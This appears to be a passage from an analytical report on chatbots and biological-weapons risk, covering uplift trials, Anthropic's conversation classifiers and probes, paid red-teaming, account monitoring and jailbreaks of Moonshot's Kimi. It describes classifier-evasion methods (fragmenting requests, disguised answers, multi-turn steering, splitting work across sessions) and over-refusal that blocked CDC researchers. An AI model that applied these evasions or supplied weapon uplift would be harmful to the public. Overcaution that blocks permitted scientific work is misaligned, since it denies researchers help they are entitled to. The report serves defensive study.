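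The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack.

The transcripts are good evidence that chatbots available to the public would discuss the subject at length, and that specialists took some of the answers seriously. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous the answers were, because the scientists chose which conversations to share and the article does not give the number of harmless or useless ones they left out. Relman and Esvelt also had the expertise to know what to ask and to recognise a good answer, which a novice might lack.

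### The ChatGPT users

According to the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 story, hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked about poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Pearl thought the story strongly implied that these were real users, not testers. Experts found some of the answers "deadly accurate", and OpenAI employees believed that someone with high-school biology could follow some of them.

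"Hundreds" refers to everyone who asked, whether or not they received a dangerous answer. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article, reports that ChatGPT gave some users more detail than others and that the number of detailed answers is not public. No one has confirmed whether the users were planning crimes or testing the chatbot. A student who understands an explanation may still be unable to carry out what it describes.

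OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. Poisons cannot spread from person to person, so the finding is less alarming as a sign of mass-casualty attacks. The focus on poisons is less reassuring about the risk of murder, because using a poison can take much less skill than producing a virus.

OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, and CybersecAsia notes that no American law required it to. The company told the Journal that it refers users to law enforcement when it sees a credible real-world danger. It evidently decided that none of these cases qualified, although one user had reportedly spoken of harming family members with a poison. The bans cut off the accounts but could not establish whether anyone had acted on an answer, which a police inquiry might have done.

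OpenAI also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and tests them before release. But The Decoder reports that company executives told staff the models should not refuse too often because that would block health researchers.

### Measuring uplift

The experts who read these conversations could judge whether an answer was accurate, but not how much it added to what the user could have found elsewhere. To measure uplift, researchers give the same task to two groups of similar people, assigned at random, and let only one group use a model. Graders then mark the results without knowing who had the model. One simple measure is the risk ratio,

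$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{internet}}}$$

where *p* is the share of each group that succeeds. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. The ratio has to be read together with the underlying rates, because an increase from one success in a million to five in a million is also fivefold.

Researchers also have to choose what to compare the model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which a novice planned with either the company's unreleased Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model from Moonshot. That comparison suits a developer deciding whether releasing its model would add to the existing risk, but it cannot show how much more either model helps than a search engine does. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one pathogen.

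*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites two early trials that compared chatbots with the internet, a test of GPT-4 by OpenAI and an exercise by the American research institute RAND. Neither found a significant benefit from using a chatbot. Four studies with newer models reached different results, at least partly because they set different tasks.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute had non-experts write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025). Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked 527 people with little training to plan attacks, 139 of them with biological weapons (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift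 Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices work in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

| Study | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Solving biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
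| UK AISI | Writing a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Planning a biological attack | No material uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6%; risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Models helped a great deal with questions and written protocols but had no clear effect on finished laboratory work. The same pattern appears in the review.

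In the computer-based study, novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Participants used ordinary models for hours at a time, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This suggests that a determined user may not need a jailbreak to get much of the useful information.

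In the British study, the model group's odds of writing a feasible protocol, meaning one with no essential part missing, were 4.7 times the internet group's. The institute tried out a selection of the protocols in a laboratory to check its grading. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* overstated the result by describing success as "almost five times more likely", because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the model group did, which is 2.7 times the share and would still be a large benefit.

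### Expert-level answers without uplift

Participants in the Amazon study had to plan a whole attack, from acquiring resources to deployment, rather than just a protocol. Up to six experts rated each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed. Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the rating scale. It also had to appear both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to improve an existing plan.

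This rule is demanding, and a small benefit could fail to meet it. But the design made uplift easier to find in one respect, because the people who revised their plans with the model had a second day to work on them, and no group had a second day without the model. Biology still showed the least uplift of the four kinds of weapon. The only material uplift was for radiological weapons, and Amazon says it retrained the model and updated its filters before wider release.

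The experts nevertheless rated the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert's in 19% of the biology plans made with its help. So an answer can impress a specialist without giving a novice a better plan than a search engine would. The experts' lowest average estimates for the biology plans made with the model were a 7% chance of leading to the release of a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these are guesses about plans nobody carried out.

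### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to testing what a novice could physically do. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus. About half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

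So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with models did get further, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

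Modest help with each task could matter over a long job. If people have a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, 6.4% will finish all three. Raising each chance to 50% nearly doubles that share to 12.5%, but a trial of this size would usually fail to detect the change.

The models also made mistakes that novices could not easily spot, particularly when recommending materials. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Some participants may have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access to them never uploaded a photograph of their work.

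METR (2026), which tests AI models, published one co-author's reflections on the trial. The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But such trials could underestimate what a model can do for people who learn to use it well. Their results also go out of date quickly. Developers released four new leading models during this one, and the models that Cisco could have tested in July 2026 were about a year newer. Reflection was only beginning its own laboratory trials in November 2026.

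Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold is well above the top of Hong and colleagues' range for mid-2025 models.

### Public information and practical skill

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the Times that the scientists' transcripts did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google said its biologists had found Gemini's answers to Esvelt harmless and already public. Esvelt thought a biologist could fairly easily turn one of Claude's answers into something dangerous to people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed and distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act.

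The argument that the information is already public is the weaker of the two. In all four studies, the comparison group could search the same public information, yet novices with models did far better on questions and protocols. A chatbot can do much of the work of finding scattered material, understanding it and fitting it together. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create a new risk or only make existing information easier to find, but easier access also counts as uplift if it lets more people succeed.

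Sanderford's distinction has better support, from both the Amazon study and the laboratory trial. But it doesn't show whether a particular answer is safe, and the companies are poorly placed to be the only judges of that because they sell the chatbots.

Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, argued that practical skill matters. According to The Star, he compared a virus to a fine Swiss watch and asked whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take one apart and put it back together. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise states that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. The low success rates in the larger trial fit this view.

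Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and to past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. They use these cases to identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a model can put those things into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

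The dialogues are evidence of what models can write, but they include no comparison with people who had only the internet, and accurate guidance doesn't prove that a novice could follow it. One bomb-maker's success shows that a determined amateur can master difficult chemistry, but not how many who try would succeed or whether the same is true of viruses. The laboratory trial is the better test of the conclusion. About 95% of its novices failed to complete the core tasks, even with newer models and no classifiers.

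That trial also gives some support to their doubts about tacit knowledge. Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet to help them, and 55% of the internet group succeeded at one task that researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. Lack of practical skill was a serious barrier, but some novices overcame it within eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. A real attacker would also have to find the laboratory and the materials, a step that Hong and colleagues left out.

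Neither side has much evidence about people who are already skilled. Palacios told the Times that he did worry about experienced actors using AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which studies catastrophic risks, raised a similar concern, that a trained group could use a chatbot to work out why its experiments had failed. Such people could spot a wrong answer and might need only one missing piece of information. The concern is practical, as with the scientists whose accounts Anthropic blocked in September 2026. METR calls for trials with experts but warns that they will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

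In one reported case, Indian police arrested a physician in August 2025 and accused him of trying to extract a toxin for an attack. An investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-assisted search. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had asked for information already available online. The case does not show that the answers helped him make progress.

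### A finding that outsiders cannot grade

Even if biologists could grade Cisco's transcripts and found the answers accurate, that would confirm a serious failure of the safeguards but would not establish uplift, as Amazon's 19% figure illustrates. Establishing uplift would require a trial with the same models.

In the laboratory trial, participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the trial, and nearly all of them still fell short. A novice relying on jailbreaks would probably have to get past the safeguards repeatedly over weeks, and each attempt would give the developer another chance to notice. An expert who needed one specific answer might get it in five turns.

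## Safeguards that judge conversations and accounts

Six months before the Wall Street Journal's story, Anthropic described a filter that evaluates each reply in the context of the conversation leading up to it. Its previous filter checked messages and replies separately, and attackers had found ways past it that could be detected only by checking the two together.

### Filters that read the whole exchange

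Anthropic presented the previous filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The constitution is a written set of rules on what the filter should block and allow. Anthropic generated artificial conversations from these rules and trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's message, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it, without seeing the user's message.

On 5,000 real conversations with Claude, this pair raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computing the model needed by 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both increases as obstacles to wide use.

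They also found two weaknesses in it. An attacker could get a forbidden request past the first classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless text, or get the answer past the second by having the model disguise it. Such attacks can make the model's answers less accurate. When the team applied two of them to a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

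The replacement, called an exchange classifier, checks the user's message, then checks the reply every few words against the whole conversation, and can stop the model partway through an answer. It required 50% more computing than the old pair. To reduce this, the next version used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the model produces anyway as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores:

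$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher *z* means the exchange looks more harmful. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The probe was hard to train because each example had a single label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score text as it appears. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin identically, and ordinary training would have taught the probe to give that shared opening an intermediate score. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the passages the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, which let it give harmless openings low scores. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

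Paid attackers went after each version, looking for a single method that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk flaw if it worked on at least six of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
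|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers found too few flaws to rank the four systems. If the oldest and newest were equally hard to break and every attempt was independent, the newest would still look at least this much better by chance about one time in seven. The team also changed the questions and payments partway through. But all four systems were hard to break. Even against the oldest, attackers made about 53,000 attempts for each high-risk flaw they found.

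These results are not comparable with Cisco's success rates, because Cisco counted every attack that obtained something forbidden, while a single dangerous answer obtained in five turns would not count as a high-risk flaw under Anthropic's definition. The flaw counts also don't separate gradual steering from other methods, and the team designed the exchange classifier mainly to catch disguised requests and answers. The classifier should help against steering, since its input includes the earlier turns, but these tests don't measure how much.

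The paid attackers also didn't find every working method. None of them found one that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the third version. Expert testers outside the programme found methods that worked across most questions, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The 0.05% for the newest system comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the filter ran in the background without blocking anyone. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old pair refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the new design. The reduction in computing is clearer. If the old pair still added 23% to the computing, the newest system would add less than 1%. The extra computing is therefore no longer a strong reason for a developer to judge messages one at a time.

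### OpenAI's defences and outside tests

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute followed by one that uses more, but its first check for GPT-5 tested whether the text concerned biology, while Anthropic's tests for signs of an attack. The checks on the model's internal activity that OpenAI added with GPT-5.6 resemble Anthropic's probe.

For its next major model, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns. OpenAI gives the attackers a limited number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it withstands all of them, which is demanding when many attempts are allowed.

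Chang's remark about persistent users left open how persistent they have to be, which a score for each budget would address. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, including against attackers OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI ran these tests without the product's filters, so the improvement is in the model's refusals.

OpenAI has also begun to connect separate conversations. Its safety context safeguard combines warning signs from several of a user's chats, and OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message revealed the user's intent. The company also trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. In an account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations as part of its work against cyberattacks.

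Tests by UK AISI, the British government's institute, suggest that the best safeguards have become much harder to break. In December 2025 it reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Two models don't establish an industry-wide trend, and the institute found that safeguards vary between models. It had also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

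### Watching the account

A filter that reads only the current conversation will miss a task that someone has spread over several. Account-level monitoring looks for such tasks across everything a user does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before.

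One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous but can also be useful in vaccine research. It suggested that civilians would do the work at a military research institute, and Anthropic investigated. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer its service.

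The filter blocked the request, but it could not have uncovered the platform by reading that one conversation. To do that, investigators needed to know where the traffic came from and how the accounts were connected. In another of the biological cases, they traced logins to internet addresses also used by a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons show more directly how users split up their work. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets divided the task among many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. In a Russian case, a buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses, and each request looked like routine office work.

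However, monitoring is often slow. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous virus. Because of the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models, this person could use only its weakest ones, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another case, a user drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. Bans may not last either. The platform's operator regained access within days.

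An account may also be shared by several people. The user who drafted the grant application came through a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and its history mixed all their work. A new account with a single five-turn conversation has hardly any history to examine, so account-level monitoring suits long projects better than short attacks like those Cisco reported in July.

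### Uncertain intentions

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists in the biological cases meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It also feared that identifying them could put them in danger.

In two cases involving toxins, the stated goals were largely medical. One researcher asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports, which is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation, such as commercial secrecy. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

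Anthropic could close the accounts without determining what the researchers intended, because in both toxin cases it cited its rules on where customers may be located. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken those rules, and Anthropic would have had to decide whether the research itself justified a ban.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and said some had notable dual-use potential. This count doesn't measure how common misuse is among Claude's users, because Anthropic searched only traffic it had already linked to these institutions.

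### The cost in privacy

Anthropic examined unpublished grant applications, research plans and progress reports to assess these cases. Most of the research efforts in the 30-day search were ordinary science, so much of the work that such a search exposes is legitimate. Anthropic shared its findings about the reseller platform with governments and other AI companies.

The company presents some of this access as a benefit. It wrote that researchers accidentally disclose secrets that can help others prepare for biological threats, and that AI companies now see things that governments don't. The same access would let a company learn a lot about an honest scientist's unpublished ideas.

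Monitoring also requires a developer to keep conversations for some time so that it can search them for patterns. Some services promise "zero data retention", meaning they store nothing, and the platform in the first case used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires some retention, but a hospital or drug company may have good reasons to want no copy of its conversations kept.

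This conflict is smaller for a conversation-level filter, which needs the text only during the conversation, when the model already receives it to reply. A company that relied only on such filters could delete each conversation when it ended, but it could not then recognise a project spread over many sessions.

### When the filter stops the wrong people

The clearest reported example of over-refusal is still The Next Web's report that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. The article does not specify which outbreak, but it may have been the one aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius in May 2026 (Stobbe, 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*).

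The Next Web does not report how many researchers Claude blocked, what they had asked or whether the delay affected their work. It is also unclear whether the model refused or a classifier stopped the answer.

Anthropic has broadened Claude's restrictions on biology over time. Its tests showed that models from 2025 fell well short of giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. It could no longer be sure of this for newer models, so it gave them, and Claude Fable 5 in particular, stronger safeguards that cover a wide range of dual-use biology.

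Even a filter with a very low false-alarm rate can block many scientists. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day and its filter blocks 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's trial. That is 50,000 requests. Suppose also that 1% of all requests come from 50,000 biologists who send 20 each. If the blocks were spread evenly across all users, each biologist would have about a 1% chance of being blocked on a given day, so the filter would block about 500 biologists a day.

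But a filter for biological weapons will mostly stop requests about biology. If all the blocks fell on the biologists, they would lose 5% of their requests. The chance that one of them is blocked at least once in a day is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{f}{b}\right)^n$$

where *f* is the share of all requests that the filter blocks, *b* is the share that come from biologists, and *n* is the number each biologist sends. With *f* = 0.0005, *b* = 0.01 and *n* = 20, the chance is 64%, or about 32,000 people a day.

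In reality the blocks would be concentrated among users in certain fields. A virologist might encounter several a day and a botanist might never see one, so the filter would affect fewer people, but more severely, than if the blocks were spread evenly. Those people would include the specialists a health agency needs in an outbreak. Anthropic's probe may add to the problem, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

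If ten of the users in this example were trying to make a weapon, and the filter caught all 20 requests from each of them, those would be 200 of the 50,000 blocks. The other 99.6% would be false alarms. A somewhat better filter wouldn't solve this, because there are so many more scientists than weapon-makers.

A developer can make the filter more lenient. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%. The same cut would reduce the number of biologists blocked each day in the example from 32,000 to about 7,000. But a more lenient filter may also block fewer dangerous requests.

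### Verified access

Developers can also verify a scientist's identity and then relax the filters for that person, as OpenAI does for some vetted organisations. Anthropic concluded from its five cases that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. A classifier processes only text, and an honest scientist and a weapon-maker may write the same request. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report Anthropic's view that developers will need information about accounts and institutions to tell whether a user is legitimate.

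This would probably have solved the CDC's problem if the agency had enrolled before the outbreak. It would also let a developer keep strict filters for the public while withholding less from people who work in medicine. Scientists at small institutions, or in countries where a developer doesn't offer its service, might find it harder to qualify.

Verifying users' identities does not establish what they intend. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's cases appeared to have real positions and respectable projects, so a credential check might have cleared them. Scientists may not know the purpose of their work either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

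Trusted users therefore still need some monitoring, and an incident at Anthropic shows what can happen without it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use turned off the filters for the company's contractors. It also turned off logging, so the system didn't record suspicious conversations or send them for review. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

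Anthropic later had the model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This review could have missed dangerous conversations that the model didn't flag.

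The contractors had not gone through a verified-access programme for biologists, but such a programme would carry the same risk if it removed both the filters and the records. Anthropic could investigate afterwards only because it still had the original transcripts. A safer programme would block verified scientists less often but monitor them more closely, so they would give up some privacy in exchange for better access.

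### Models beyond the reach of these defences

If one company blocks a dangerous request, the user can send it to another company's model. The platform in Anthropic's first case automatically sent biology requests to models with more permissive safeguards. Its developer used Claude to write much of the code and described the feature as a fix for excessive refusals.

Some developers' safeguards are much weaker than others', as FAR.AI found when it compared attack costs. Mindgard, for example, jailbroke two of Moonshot's Kimi models, which then gave advice on carrying out assassinations and making biological weapons.

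Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. Mindgard said Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September. By then Mindgard had published its findings.

Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. Even if that is true, a high refusal rate may offer little protection against one effective jailbreak. Vallance reports that Moonshot told the BBC it welcomed outside scrutiny as a way to build safer AI.

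Moonshot can improve the filters on its own service, but Kimi is an open-weight model, so people can run their own copies without those filters. They can also retrain a copy to refuse less. Moonshot can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or see how they use them, so conversation-level filters and account-level monitoring will work on those copies only if the people running them add these safeguards.

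Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3, which TechInformed reports has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. A company, university or government with enough hardware could run the model, and the licence permits them to modify and distribute it. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but that result is not evidence about biology.

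A model's capabilities can also spread without its safeguards through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using fake accounts to distill Claude on a large scale. It also reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied conversations contain little about biology, so a filter that looks for dangerous biology would not stop them. Anthropic competes with these companies and therefore has an interest in the accusation, but the research finding doesn't depend on whether the accusation is true.

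Governments could require stronger safeguards, at least within their own borders. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. A review limited to those models would not cover Kimi. Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, doubted that international regulation would keep pace with AI. He and Mindgard's founder called for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. This would be harder with a downloaded model, because its developer has no account to ban and no conversations to hand over.
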